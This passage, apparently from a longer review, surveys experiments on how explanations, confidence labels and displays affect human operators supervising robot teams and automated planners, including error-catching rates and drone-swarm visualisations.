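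Advice without reasons seems to have saved these participants a couple of seconds but helped them little otherwise. In 20 practice missions without advice, they chose the right vehicle about 83% of the time and took 14 seconds. With advice, the figures above work out at about 82% for the basic display and between 86% and 87% for the fuller display. This isn't a fair comparison, because the practice missions came first and people improve.

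### Telling operators how confident the adviser is

The other 67 participants also saw whether the adviser was "highly" or "somewhat" confident, and learned in training that these labels meant 90% and 60% confidence. The labels were accurate, as 45 of the 50 highly confident recommendations and 30 of the 50 somewhat confident ones were correct in each block of 100 missions.

The labels made no overall difference to accuracy, time, workload or trust, but participants did use them. They accepted 91% of good recommendations when the label was high and 87% when it was lower. They rejected 64% of bad recommendations when the label was high and 74% when it was lower. Participants were more likely to agree with any recommendation when the label was high, but the labels didn't make them better at telling good recommendations from bad ones, so the effects on accuracy roughly cancelled out over the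 experiment.

Tatasciore and colleagues had hoped that participants who saw a low-confidence label would look at the reasons and find the mistake there. They found no sign of this, as the label's effects were about the same with the fuller display as with the basic one. The worrying case for a supervisor is a planner that labels a bad plan "highly confident" because its map lacks something, since operators would check that plan less.

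Confidence labels might be more useful to someone who is busy with other work and can't check every recommendation. Tatasciore and colleagues point out that participants had a second task in the studies where graded warnings helped, but not in their own study.

### Convoy routes, reasons and the age of a report

*Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) reports two experiments, each with 60 people recruited at the University of Central Florida. Participants guided a convoy of their own vehicle, an aerial drone and an unmanned ground vehicle through a simulated town. They also watched camera feeds for threats and answered questions from their commander. Over three missions, an adviser called RoboLeader made 18 suggestions to leave the planned route, six of which were wrong.

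Twenty people saw each of three versions of the adviser's messages. The shortest only recommended a change of route. The next added a reason, such as dense fog in the area. The longest also stated how old the information was, for example one hour.

A suggestion was wrong when the original route was safe. The commander's messages contained the facts needed to see this, but they were mixed in with messages for other units. Wright and colleagues counted each acceptance of a wrong suggestion as complacency, meaning too little checking of the automation. This count also includes acceptances by people who checked but misjudged the situation.

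In the first experiment, the map showed possible hazards only on the planned route. In the second, it also showed them on the suggested route, and the reasons were longer, listing the hazards on both routes and the weight given to each.

| Hazards on the map | Message | Bad suggestions accepted, of 6 | Good suggestions rejected, of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned route only | Recommendation | 3.25 | 0.85 |
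| | With reason | 1.14 | 1.10 |
| | With reason and age | 2.65 | 0.75 |
| Both routes | Recommendation | 1.00 | 3.75 |
| | With reason | 0.90 | 3.80 |
| | With reason and age | 1.50 | 3.10 |

When the map showed only one route's hazards, giving a reason cut the share of bad suggestions that participants accepted from 54% to 19%. Adding the age of the information undid most of this reduction. Giving a reason alone led participants to reject almost no additional good suggestions. Decision times and overall workload did not differ significantly between the groups.

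Participants could have found everything in the reason elsewhere on the screen, but the reason probably showed them which fact to check. Someone who reads that a suggestion is meant to avoid fog, and remembers a message that the fog has cleared, can reject it at once. This is model reconciliation in reverse, since here the planner has the outdated fact and the operator can correct it. In Tatasciore and colleagues' vehicle-selection task, the mistakes were oversights and miscalculations in the adviser's scoring. Participants had to compare symbols and sums to catch them, and the reasons did little to help them reject wrong advice. This difference in the type of mistake may explain the results, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to prove it. A designer could test the explanation by putting both kinds of mistake into one task.

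It is harder to explain why showing the age of the report did harm. Wright and colleagues think the age made the message ambiguous, and that participants who were unsure deferred to the adviser. Participants had no guidance on when a report was too old to rely on. A report of fog might be useless after four hours, while a report of a blocked road could stay accurate for days. In the earlier example of robot R2, displaying the age of its last report helped the operator see that the team's plan might no longer hold. But an age is likely to help only if the operator knows what to do about it, which is another reason to use an agreed deadline rather than just a number of minutes.

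Participants in the first experiment may also have agreed more readily because they were told that the suggested route would be at least as safe as the original one. Accepting a bad suggestion therefore looked harmless, and a participant with a camera feed to watch had little reason to spend long deciding.

In the second experiment, the messages made no significant difference to how many bad suggestions people accepted. People who were given no reasons accepted only one in six, which left little room for improvement. That can't fully explain why the messages didn't help, because this group also rejected almost a third of the good suggestions, and the group given reasons rejected just as many.

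Applying the formula for d′ to the group averages gives rough values for both experiments. In the first, d′ was about 1.4 for the bare recommendation, 2.2 with the reason and 1.7 with the age added. In the second, the corresponding values were 1.5, 1.5 and 1.3. Among people who got no reasons, then, the extra hazards on the second map hardly changed how well they told good suggestions from bad, but made them object more often. They accepted far fewer bad suggestions than people with the poorer map, but made fewer correct choices overall, 13.2 out of 18 against 14.1. The two experiments used different people, so this comparison is weaker than those within each experiment.

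The groups were also small, with twenty people each. Wright and colleagues chose that number to have an 83% chance of detecting a medium-to-large effect, so the second experiment could easily have missed a small one. Its result limits the first finding rather than contradicting it. Reasons helped a lot when operators had little information about the situation and were inclined to follow the adviser, but had no measurable effect when operators already had information about the hazards. Differences between people seemed to matter more in that case. For instance, participants with lower working-memory scores accepted more bad suggestions, though these scores explained only about 8% of the variation.

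In the first experiment, choosing a display by its trust ratings would have led to worse decisions. The group that got reasons made the best decisions but reported the lowest trust in the adviser, 54.4 on a questionnaire scored from 12 to 84. The group that also got the age of the information reported the highest trust, 61.6, but accepted more than twice as many bad suggestions as the first group.

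### Why a better planner's mistakes are harder to catch

Tatasciore and colleagues summarise earlier experiments with unmanned vehicles. In several of them, reasons mainly helped people accept good advice rather than reject bad advice. In a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues, however, participants with more transparency agreed with the adviser more, rejected fewer of its bad recommendations and became less able to tell good recommendations from bad ones.

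In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) told participants before each block of missions how reliable the adviser would be. The fuller display helped participants reject bad advice only when the adviser was less reliable. The researchers suspected that people who expect good advice don't examine the reasons closely enough to find the mistake.

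This is a problem for real supervisors, because nobody would deploy a planner that is wrong a quarter or a third of the time. Experimenters need that many errors to have enough to count, but a planner in service might produce one bad plan in fifty. An operator who has approved 49 good plans in a row has learned that reading the reasons is a waste of time. None of these experiments tested such low error rates, but if the finding holds there, reasons will help least with the rare bad plans that operators most need to catch.

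More recent work has not settled the matter. In one of the experiments in *Transparent systems, opaque results* (2025), an adviser called Caskade recommended manoeuvres, eight of which were wrong. Participants who saw its reasoning followed 60.6% of the wrong recommendations, and those who didn't followed 51.3%. The difference isn't statistically significant, and given the standard errors, the true effect could be anything from a reduction of about 8 percentage points to an increase of about 26. The study therefore can't show that seeing the reasoning made people more gullible, but it also provides no evidence that it made them more vigilant. Participants weren't following blindly, since across both groups they followed 75.3% of the correct recommendations and 56.6% of the wrong ones.

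Researchers have also begun to test whether operators should choose for themselves how much reasoning to see. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (2025) based its sample size on the average benefit in the same laboratory's earlier experiments, which was 0.43 standard deviations. This small-to-medium effect is a fair guide to what a designer could expect from a fixed display in this type of task.

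Reviews of the wider literature are more favourable. Tatasciore and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Sargent, Walters and Wickens (2023) and two narrative reviews to support the conclusion that transparency can make people use automation more accurately without slowing them down or adding to their workload. Bhaskara's 2017 review, which covered only five studies, was more cautious. It found that giving reasons generally helped, that adding still more information sometimes hurt, and that nobody yet knew how much information to show or what kind. Both conclusions fit the experiments described here, because accuracy can improve while the number of bad plans accepted stays the same or grows, which a review that reports only accuracy will miss.

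Some of the evidence comes from experts in realistic simulators, including nuclear plant operators and, in a 2024 study by van de Merwe and colleagues, ship navigators. Tatasciore and colleagues report that such studies have also generally found better performance with transparency. Drawing on the navigation study, they warn that when a decision is urgent, reading the reasons takes up time needed to act.

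### Scripted reasons and the missing robots

In all the vehicle experiments, the researchers wrote the adviser's reasons or programmed the errors in them. This let them show different people the same mistake, but it also guaranteed that the displayed reasons matched the real basis for the advice, which may not be true of real systems. For example, when the display in the vehicle-selection task showed that the adviser had ignored the rain, that was exactly why its score was wrong. The robot controllers discussed earlier sometimes wrote one thing and did another, and a participant who had learned to rely on scripted reasons would be badly prepared for that. The next section covers experiments on whether explanations that a planner computes for itself help people.

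Participants also had a simpler choice than operators usually do. They accepted one plan or took the alternative, and one of the two was always right. They couldn't approve part of a plan, change a goal or ask a question, as the supervisors of an offshore robot team can. In the vehicle-selection task, they learned after every mission whether the adviser had been right. A real operator who rejects a plan rarely finds out how it would have gone, and so takes much longer to learn when to trust the adviser.

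Most of the participants were students, with an average age of 20 or 21 in the studies by Tatasciore and Wright. Their motivation is a concern, as well as their experience. The researchers excluded three people from Wright's first experiment and two from the second because they fell asleep during their sessions. Professional operators might read reasons more carefully because they would be responsible for a bad plan, or skip them because they had already seen many good plans.

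The reasons shown in these experiments concern an adviser's recommendation rather than the robots' own intentions, which is the most important gap for robot teams. Hawk and Panther have no plans until the participant approves one. They don't claim tasks, swap them, lose contact or continue with an old plan after a teammate has changed course. A message that Hawk is the fastest aircraft explains why it suits the job, but that kind of message wouldn't explain why R1 drives past the nearer site, because the reason depends on where R2 is. An interface could score well in all these experiments even if its operator couldn't tell what a team is committed to doing.

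Two experiments studied a robot's own behaviour more directly by having people watch one robot act. In *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member* (Boyce, Chen and colleagues, 2015), 45 students monitored a simulated ground robot travelling with a squad of soldiers and answered questions about what it was doing. One group saw only the robot's current status, another also saw the terrain features that influenced it, and a third also saw its predicted status and the uncertainty. The groups did not differ significantly in situation awareness or workload, but with 15 people in each, the experiment could have detected only large differences.

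A 2016 experiment by Selkowitz and colleagues, which Bhaskara describes, used the same robot concept but found that people understood the situation better when the display included the robot's reasoning and the outcome it predicted. The advantage disappeared when the display also showed uncertainty, using half-transparent blocks beside the solid ones for predicted resource use. One solid block and one half-transparent one meant that the robot expected to use few resources but might use a moderate amount. Participants had to interpret these blocks while watching the scene for a target.

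## Experiments with explanations generated from the plan

Researchers could script the reasons for the simulated military missions, but nobody can write answers in advance to every question an operator might ask about a working robot team, so the software has to compute them from the plan. An experiment with computed explanations tests both the method that generates them and the person using them. If people do badly, the explanation may have left out what they needed, or they may have missed it on the screen.

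### From a proposed reassignment to a written answer

Schneider and colleagues designed CE-MRS for an operator who checks a team's plan before the robots set out. Its explanations should help the operator find mistakes in the planner's information as well as understand the plan. Most methods for explaining plans assume that the plan is right and that the operator only needs to understand it.

In CE-MRS, the operator asks why a certain robot isn't doing a certain task. The operator can combine several such questions into one alternative allocation, and the planner then computes a new schedule and routes for it. The alternative can fail because a robot lacks the equipment for its task, a task would start before another one it depends on, or no route exists. CE-MRS should then give information about the cause.

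If the alternative works, the software compares the two plans on which robot does each task, how long each task takes, how long each robot is busy and when the whole team finishes. It keeps every change of robot but filters out differences in time below 10%. Schneider and colleagues chose this cut-off by simulating many questions and finding that raising it further changed little. The software then uses templates to turn the remaining differences into sentences, adding the robots' capacities, equipment and speeds where these might be the reason.

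In one example from the paper, the plan sends an ambulance to clear a pile of debris called D1, and the operator asks why the dump truck isn't doing it. The answer makes these points:

- Both vehicles can do D1. Their carrying capacities and equipment follow as numbers in brackets.
- The operator's version takes 63.4 minutes instead of 45.55, which the answer gives as 32% more.
- D1 itself takes 154% more time, with the ambulance driving at 40 m/s and the dump truck at 4 m/s.
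- Another pile of debris takes 25% less time, and a rescue takes 45% more.

The ambulance's speed reveals the mistake, because 40 m/s (144 km/h) is implausible in a disaster area. The correct speed in the study was 8 m/s. An operator who notices the error can correct the entry and run the planner again.

The percentages are less helpful. Going from 45.55 to 63.4 minutes is an increase of 39%, not 32%. The printed figure fits if the software divided the difference by the average of the two times. If it calculated all its percentages that way, "154% more" means the dump truck takes nearly eight times as long over D1, while most readers would assume two and a half times.

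The wording can also mislead. In the paper's example of a mistaken task requirement, the entry for D1 lists two kinds of required equipment. The ambulance has only one and the dump truck has only the other, so by these numbers neither could do the job. Yet according to the sentence, both "can work" D1. To find the mistake, an operator has to compare the strings of numbers and ignore the words around them.

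### Errors repaired and errors approved

Schneider and colleagues tested CE-MRS with 22 people. Each worked through six rescue scenarios with four robots (a dump truck, two fire trucks and an ambulance) and seven tasks, such as clearing debris, setting up a camp and rescuing people. The researchers planted five errors in each of four scenarios and none in the other two. Half of the participants received CE-MRS explanations, and the other half used a rival method, CMAoE, which shows a table of the time each robot would gain or lose. Participants who suspected errors could ask about alternatives and correct entries one by one. Participants finished each scenario by declaring the problem description correct or by saying that it still had errors they couldn't fix.

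With CE-MRS, participants fixed 62.7% of the 20 planted errors, compared with 29.5% with CMAoE. They also made fewer unnecessary changes, 1.3 on average versus 5.2.

Participants' final judgements of whether the description was now correct were right only 18.2% of the time with CE-MRS and 22.7% with CMAoE. These figures match 8 and 10 correct judgements out of 44, which would be 11 people judging four faulty scenarios each. If the researchers counted this way, most of the wrong judgements were approvals of a faulty description. In the CMAoE group, every faulty scenario still had at least one error at the end, so all 34 wrong judgements were approvals. In the CE-MRS group, 33 of the 44 scenarios still had an error. Participants misjudged 36, and at most 11 of those were correct descriptions, so they approved a faulty one at least 25 times.

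Participants had done better before seeing any explanations, when 77.3% of the CE-MRS group's judgements and 69.7% of the CMAoE group's were right. Those scores are less impressive than they look, since calling every plan faulty would have scored 67%. The later question was also harder, because someone who has fixed four of five errors is looking at a much more sensible plan and has probably begun to feel finished.

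Schneider and colleagues point out that neither method was designed to assess whether a whole solution is right. Each answer covers one alternative, so an operator can miss a wrong entry if none of their questions brings it up. Someone approving real plans would also need another check. Software that compares each entry with the robot's data sheet would probably catch an ambulance speed of 40 m/s without needing a generated explanation.

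### Why CMAoE did worse

Zehtabi, Pozanco and colleagues (2023) introduced CMAoE in *Contrastive Explanations of Centralized Multi-agent Optimization Solutions* for a different purpose, to answer people who are unhappy with a decision that affects a group. In the paper's example, Alice asks why her bed isn't in a shared storage room. The method adds her bed as a requirement, solves the problem again while changing as little else as possible, and reports that Bob's bed would have to be removed. Bob's bed is worth 4 to him and Alice's is worth 2 to her, so the group would lose 2.

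The method assumes that the altered problem is solvable. In Schneider and colleagues' study, the problem sometimes had no solution because a wrong entry for a robot's equipment or a task's requirements ruled out the operator's alternative. CMAoE users then saw only the message "Error in foil. Cannot Run".

Of the 20 planted errors, eight concerned the robots' capacities and equipment, ten concerned the tasks' requirements and only two concerned speeds. Both methods produced an explanation for speed errors, and the groups didn't differ significantly in how many of these they fixed. CE-MRS had significant advantages only for the other two types, where CMAoE could return an error message instead of an explanation.

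This makes the missing explanations a plausible cause of much of the gap, but how much can't be determined from this study. With two speed errors per person and 11 people per group, the study could easily have missed a real difference on those errors. CMAoE was also at a disadvantage because its table listed only minutes, even when the alternative was feasible, so participants never saw the wrong capacity or requirement. CE-MRS printed capacities and requirements next to each other.

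A fairer baseline would at least name the missing equipment when an alternative fails. Another useful condition would highlight the entries for the robots and task in question without computing an alternative. If people repaired as many errors with highlighting alone, the benefit of CE-MRS would come from helping them proofread rather than from contrastive explanation.

### Judging routes after corrections to the map

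Chakraborti and colleagues tested model reconciliation with people in both roles, the robot's and the commander's. In the robot's role, 22 people had to mark changes on a teammate's outdated map to convince the teammate that a route was correct and the best available. Those given no further instructions mostly marked every difference. Those told to use as little information as possible mostly marked the smallest set of corrections that made the route the best one.

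This supports the theory of minimal explanations only in part. People can produce them, but they did so when the researchers asked them to be brief. The maps had few differences and nobody was short of time, so marking every difference took little effort. Participants were also more convinced that map corrections were necessary than that they were sufficient. Some added written comparisons with specific routes the teammate might have had in mind, or compared costs.

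In one study, 27 people played the commander and judged whether each of 12 routes was the best one or merely workable. They sometimes asked for explanations of routes that were already the best on their own map. Those who asked for an explanation mostly reached the right conclusion, though the paper shows the rates only in a chart. Most participants agreed that the explanations were helpful and easy to understand, and a majority strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had grown.

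Participants could have judged every complete explanation correctly just by answering "best", because these explanations always proved that the route was the best one. Explanations that covered only the actions in the plan were a better test, because on some maps they showed that the route was workable but not that it was the best. Participants generally judged these correctly too, which suggests that they weren't just agreeing with the robot.

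But the robot never made a serious mistake. The researchers warned participants that they would lose 400 points for accepting a route the robot couldn't follow, though they included no such routes. The study therefore can't show what a commander would do if the robot mistook a shadow for rubble and sent a false correction.

The experiment measured the tradeoff between explaining a route and taking the expected one. On average, the robot's best routes had a cost of 5.5 and needed 2.5 corrections. Compromise routes had a cost of 8.5 and needed one correction. Routes that matched the commander's expectations needed none, but their cost was 16, almost three times that of the best routes. On these maps, the robot could have driven much less if the commander had time to read two or three corrections.

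*Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) cites this small study as evidence that model reconciliation is a natural and effective way to explain plans, but questions whether an explanation needs an optimal plan. For hybrid systems, which combine discrete decisions with continuous quantities such as battery charge, no algorithm can find the best plan in every case. The commander could then learn only that the route was better than the alternatives the planner had looked at.

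*Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) also lets users correct a household robot by contradicting its account of the scene or adding details to it. The paper's simulation tests compared the robot's replies with the expected ones. This measures whether the software responds properly to a contradiction, but not whether people notice when they should contradict the robot.

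### Predicting what learned policies will do

CE-MRS can compute an alternative by rerunning the planner. Robots that have each learned their own policy have no shared planner to rerun, so Boggess and colleagues use records of many simulated runs to answer questions.

Suppose an operator asks when robots 2 and 4 do task C. The software finds task C in the summary of each run. If the record doesn't show whether another task came before or after C, the software marks that task as uncertain. It then describes the points in the runs as lists of true-or-false facts, such as "A is done" or "robot 2 took part". Next, it searches for the shortest logical formula that separates the points where robots 2 and 4 do C from the rest. A template turns the formula into a sentence stating that both robots have to take part, A must be done, and B *may* need to be done.

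To answer a "why not" question, the software compares the situation the operator describes with the runs in which the robots did the task, and reports what is missing. To answer a question about what comes next, it lists the tasks that directly followed and, separately, those that may follow.

"Must" is probably too strong here. If the robots happened to do A before C in every simulated run, the answer would present A as a requirement, even if the robots could do C without it. An operator who urgently wants C done might then wait for A unnecessarily.

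The answers can also become useless when the robots work very independently. In a simulated warehouse with four robots and 19 tasks, a "when" question produced 153 uncertain conditions and no certain ones. This may accurately reflect how little the records establish, but people could not use such an answer to plan.

Boggess and colleagues ran separate user studies of the summaries and the answers. In the summary study, 20 people used both the new method and a comparison method that drew a separate flowchart for each robot. The new summaries consisted of a table showing which robots do which tasks and a list of ordering rules. Participants answered six questions, such as whether a robot could do a task or whether one task always had to come before another. They got 4.25 right on average with the new summaries and 3.1 with the flowcharts. Response times were similar.

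Participants' ratings barely reflected this improvement. They rated the new summaries significantly higher on only one of seven scales, completeness; the others included understanding, satisfaction and trustworthiness. Satisfaction ratings alone would therefore have given a designer little reason to switch methods. Participants had learned their scores before giving the ratings, so they could have known which method had served them better. Boggess and colleagues suspect that people liked the flowcharts because they were familiar.

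The study of answers to questions had 21 participants and used four robots and four tasks. Participants made more correct predictions with the new answers for all three types of question, and rated the new answers higher on all seven scales. The differences in correct predictions were very large, between 2.2 and 3.0 standard deviations, compared with an average of 0.43 in one laboratory's experiments on transparent advice.

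Effects that large suggest that only one version contained the answer. In one question, participants had to select every task that could follow robot 2's check of the stairs. The new explanation listed the tasks that would follow and those that might. The comparison version listed only those that would, so even a perfect reader could have missed some of the possible tasks. The result shows that people can read and apply "may" without slowing down, which is useful to know when designing a display for decentralised robots, but not that they would make better decisions about the robots.

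### Satisfaction with an allocation

Zehtabi and colleagues measured how people felt about a decision after reading CMAoE's explanation of it. They showed 207 computer science students solutions to problems such as sharing out tasks and planning vehicle routes. The solutions were deliberately very unfavourable to the students. Some students then read how much worse the group would do if they got the solution they wanted, some read who would gain and lose, and the rest read only "Sorry, this is what the algorithm generated".

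In the task-sharing problem, average satisfaction with the solution was 1.79 out of 5 before any message. It was 1.63 after the apology, 2.70 after the explanation that gave the overall loss, and 2.59 after the detailed explanation. The desire to complain fell from 3.82 to 2.67 and 2.89 with the two explanations, but was 4.00 after the apology. The apology was a good control because it shows that people didn't respond to just any message.

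Every solution in the study was the best one for the group, so people who complained less were responding sensibly. An operator can't count on a plan being the best one. If someone had entered the wrong speed for a vehicle, the same kind of table would make the operator's better idea look worse than the plan, and the operator might drop a justified complaint.

Zahedi, Sengupta and Kambhampati (2020), in *'Why didn't you allocate this task to them?'*, also studied people who are subject to a task allocation. Their software, AITA, divides tasks among human teammates by simulating a negotiation. The simulated teammates take turns proposing who does what, each trying to do as little work as possible. They reject an offer if they expect a better one later. AITA works backwards from the last possible offer to find an allocation that everyone would accept.

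A teammate who objects can propose a different allocation. In one example with two people and five tasks, a person assigned tasks 2 and 5 proposes handing over task 2. AITA restarts the negotiation from that proposal, using everyone's true costs. The explanation shows in three steps that the person would end up no better off than under the original allocation.

In the main study, 38 students judged allocations for cooking a restaurant meal and for a class project. Most thought AITA's allocation was fair. The others rated three explanations from 1 to 5.

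| Explanation | Cooking: understandable | Cooking: convincing | Project: understandable | Project: convincing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Others would refuse, without details | 4.5 | 2.33 | 4.4 | 2.8 |
| List of everyone's costs | 4.3 | 4.0 | 4.2 | 3.4 |
| Replayed negotiation | 4.5 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 4.4 |

In the class project, people were most convinced by the explanation they found hardest to understand. That would be worrying in a control room, but the pattern may be due to chance, because only people who had objected gave ratings and so each average comes from fewer than 19 people. Another 40 students saw only the replayed negotiation, for a different scenario, and found it understandable and moderately convincing.

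Someone supervising robots has a different interest in the allocation, because R1 has no preference about driving to the farther site and the operator isn't trying to avoid work. If the explanation showed that R2 would refuse to swap, the operator still wouldn't learn that the team finishes seven minutes sooner with this allocation. Replaying a negotiation would make more sense for robots that actually trade tasks, where it could show why a swap didn't happen.

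### When a full explanation did worse than none

Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, tested whether giving an explanation is better than giving none. BDI agents are programs that choose actions based on their beliefs and goals. The analysis included 104 people recruited online, who received full explanations, contrastive explanations or none. Each person judged a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone, each in three situations.

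In one situation, the drone has agreed to deliver supplies and flies towards the depot. The full explanation gives seven reasons, including that the drone's battery isn't low and that it has received no new requests. The contrastive explanation gives two: the drone isn't holding the supplies, and it isn't at the depot.

People who read contrastive explanations trusted the drone more than people who read full ones, with medians of 3.67 and 3.17 out of 5. Trust in the pancake robot differed similarly. But neither group's trust differed significantly from that of people who read no explanation. In two of the six situations, people who read full explanations were less sure that the system had done the right thing than people who read none.

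In one of those situations, a drone had agreed to guide a rescuer but flew towards a charging station because its battery was low. Everyone had already read about the low battery in the description, so the full explanation told them little new. Winikoff suggests that long or complicated explanations may lower confidence. An operator's confidence might also fall if the display already shows the battery level and an explanation repeats it along with three less relevant facts.

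The problem with the contrastive explanation was that it compared flying to the station with charging on the spot. The reason it gave was that the drone wasn't at the station, and it left out the low battery because that was a reason for both actions. An operator would more likely want to know why the drone had left the rescuer, and people preferred the full explanation in this case. Winikoff recommends letting users name the alternative themselves, which would avoid such mismatches, but the surveys showed that people often ask "why" without naming one.

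All the actions in this study were sensible, so higher trust was appropriate. The study did not test whether a short explanation would also make participants trust a drone that was making a mistake. Differences in self-rated understanding were also weak. They were significant in only one of the six situations, which could easily be chance.

### Ship's officers and automated manoeuvres

Most of these participants were students or people recruited online. In *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?*, Jose, Madsen and colleagues (2026) instead worked with four experienced ship's officers. The officers supervised software that steers a ship clear of other vessels and had to accept its proposed manoeuvre or take over.

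The software gives each possible manoeuvre a total penalty, adding up factors such as collision risk, breaches of maritime traffic rules and departure from the planned course, and chooses the manoeuvre with the lowest total. To explain the choice, it compares the manoeuvre with the original route and with one other option, such as turning the other way. It finds the factor on which the chosen manoeuvre has the largest advantage over the alternative and translates it into terms an officer can use, such as how close the ships would come to each other. It also simulates the next stretch of the voyage so that the explanation can appear before the officer has to decide.

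This selection is biased because, by definition, it leaves out every disadvantage of the software's own choice. Suppose that the proposed turn scores 2 for collision risk and 5 for leaving the course, while a gentler turn scores 6 and 3. The proposed turn wins with the lower total, 7 against 9, and the explanation mentions only its lower collision risk. The officer doesn't learn from it that the ship will stray farther from its course. CE-MRS is more balanced, since its answer about the dump truck included the task that would take less time in the operator's version.

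Four officers each watched four recorded encounters. All the officers accepted the proposed manoeuvres in the two encounters with a single ship. In the two encounters with several ships, three officers declined one manoeuvre and one officer declined the other. The three who declined the first manoeuvre wanted to talk to the other ships and agree on one that departed from the usual rules. The explanation could not have resolved this objection, because an explanation of a plan covers only the alternatives that the planner can represent, and the software had no option of making a radio call.

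The officers rated the explanations as useful for supervision and for understanding the software's reasoning. They were less sure that the information was sufficient for their decision, and their answers suggested extra workload. One officer ignored the explanations in the first encounter because the route on the map was clear enough, while another expected them to save time in complex encounters. The researchers chose the alternative in the study, but three of the four officers wanted to choose it themselves.

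Experienced officers are better able than students to notice what is missing from such an interface. But with only four officers, the study can't show how common their views are, and because all four saw the explanations, it can't show whether the explanations changed any decision. Jose and colleagues also caution that the favourable ratings may partly reflect novelty.

### Different measures, different winners

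The studies measured different things, so a good result in one doesn't confirm a good result in another.

| Study | People | What improved or rated well | Approval of good and bad plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schneider and colleagues | 22 | Error repair | Included faulty plans; final judgements were mostly wrong |
| Chakraborti and colleagues, commander's role | 27 | Recognising the best route; trust | No routes that would fail |
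| Boggess and colleagues | 20 and 21 | Correct answers and predictions; ratings in one of two studies | Not tested |
| Zehtabi and colleagues | 207 and 40 | Satisfaction; less desire to complain | Only optimal solutions |
| Zahedi and colleagues | 38 and 40 | Perceived fairness; convincing explanations | No faulty allocations |
| Winikoff | 104 | Trust, for contrastive over full explanations | Only sensible actions |
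| Jose and colleagues | 4 | Perceived usefulness | Recorded decisions, but set no right answers |

The evidence that explanations help is strongest for understanding and error repair. People could answer more questions about a team when the summary showed how its members' tasks fitted together, and they fixed more mistakes when the explanation showed them the relevant entries. Both results come from comparisons with weak alternatives, so they are better evidence that the content helped than that a particular method of explanation is best.

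Ratings were a poor guide to performance here too. In Boggess and colleagues' summary study, accuracy rose by more than a third while most ratings hardly changed.

Only Schneider and colleagues gave people faulty plans to approve, and they reported a single accuracy figure for good and bad plans together. Researchers could get separate figures from a similar experiment by including a larger number of sound plans, planting a single error in some of the others and asking people for a decision after the explanation. They would also need a group that saw no explanation. Both of Schneider and colleagues' groups saw one, so nobody knows whether either group judged the final plans better than people would have unaided.

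## Experiments with displays, speech and alerts

Even a correct explanation doesn't help an operator who missed it while watching another robot. Designers of interfaces for robot teams have to choose what to show, who speaks for the robots and in how much detail, and when to interrupt the operator. Experiments on these choices often measure whether people noticed an event or liked the interface, but fewer test whether people knew what the robots would do next or why.

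### What to draw on the screen

*Human-Collective Visualization Transparency* (Roundtree, Cody and colleagues, 2020) compared two ways of displaying four groups of 200 simulated drones over a city. Each group had to find the best new site for its base and move there, twice in a row. Drones flew out, rated the sites and recruited other drones to their favourites, much as honeybees choose a new hive. The operator could order the move once 30% of a group favoured a site, and at 50% the group moved without an order. The operator could also send ten more drones to look at a site or tell a group to abandon one.

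One display drew all 800 drones as coloured marks: yellow for exploring, green for favouring a site, and blue for committed or moving. The other drew one icon per group. Each icon had four quadrants, one for each state, and each quadrant grew brighter as more drones entered its state. A blue patch on each site brightened with the number of drones that favoured it. A swarm like this has no stored plan, so the level of support for each site is the closest thing it has to an intention.

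When the display showed every drone, the chosen sites had an average value of 90.3, where the worst site was worth 67 and the best 100. The average was higher with the group icons, but the difference was not statistically significant. Participants also answered questions during the task about the groups' current state and what would happen next. From all their measures, Roundtree and colleagues concluded that the icons gave better transparency and that people of differing abilities performed more similarly with them.

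The comparison is weaker than it sounds because the two displays were tested in separate experiments, with 28 people at one university seeing only the drones and 28 at another seeing only the icons. Besides the number of marks, the displays differed in how they showed support for a site. The icon display showed it on the site itself, while the drone display gave the count in a pop-up window. A designer could add the blue patches to a map of individual drones, but nobody knows how much of the benefit that would provide.

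Earlier experiments that Roundtree and colleagues review also gave mixed results on whether to show a group as an abstract shape or as individual robots. Operators did worse with abstract shapes when they had to send a group somewhere while avoiding an area, but did as well or better when they had to recognise a group's structure or when the radio link varied in capacity. Perhaps operators need to see the edges and the stragglers when they are steering a group, but not when they are choosing between sites. In another of these experiments, the display showed where each robot was predicted to be 20 seconds later. With this forecast, operators who received delayed data performed as well as operators who had no delay, which is a good reason to show the robots' next move as well as their current position. The same choices arise in field exercises, including one with a virtual-reality interface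 and about 100 robots.

A display can also group robots by task while still showing each one. *Extending MAPE-K to support Human-Machine Teaming* (Cleland-Huang, Agrawal and colleagues, 2022) describes Drone Response, a system for emergency missions with several drones. Each drone has a state machine that holds its current task and the events that would move it to another. The drones report their current tasks and possible changes to a ground station, which combines the reports into models that supply data to the operator's screens. A merged view could show two drones searching, one tracking a person and one flying home, along with what each might do next.

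This view is better than a caption written afterwards because the state machine controls what the drone does. It shows the drone's options, but the operator also needs to see which event caused a change to understand why it happened. Cleland-Huang and colleagues therefore want views of past decisions. They also warn about a tug-of-war between competing plans, citing two airliner crashes in which flight software kept pushing the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it. The paper supports its design with worked examples and gives no evidence of how well operators understand the merged view.

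### Plans drawn in the person's surroundings

Augmented reality draws information over a person's view of the real world, usually through a headset. *Explainable Guidance and Justification for Mental Model Alignment in Human-Robot Teams* (Luebbers and Hayes, 2024) summarises several studies in which drones advised people during a search. In one, participants walked around a large space looking for virtual mines, advised by a virtual drone with an unreliable mine sensor. The headset showed arrows to follow, a heat map of where mines were likely to be, or both.

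People who saw only arrows followed them automatically, while those who saw only the heat map stopped to think about each move. Those who had both performed best and gave the highest ratings for trust and ease of interpretation. They also departed from the drone's suggestions more freely without doing worse. This is more encouraging than a high acceptance rate because it suggests that people used the heat map to decide when to follow the arrow. Separate results for good and bad arrows would show whether they did.

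Participants became confused and frustrated when new sensor readings changed the arrows. Luebbers and Hayes therefore studied when a system should justify a change. Under their rule, the system gives a justification when the expected benefit of the update exceeds the effort of attending to it. STEAM's helicopters used a similar rule for radio messages, but here the recipient is a person. People who watched videos of several timing strategies rated this one more useful for making decisions than justifying changes constantly or at fixed intervals. These ratings are only preferences, and the viewers had no task of their own to interrupt.

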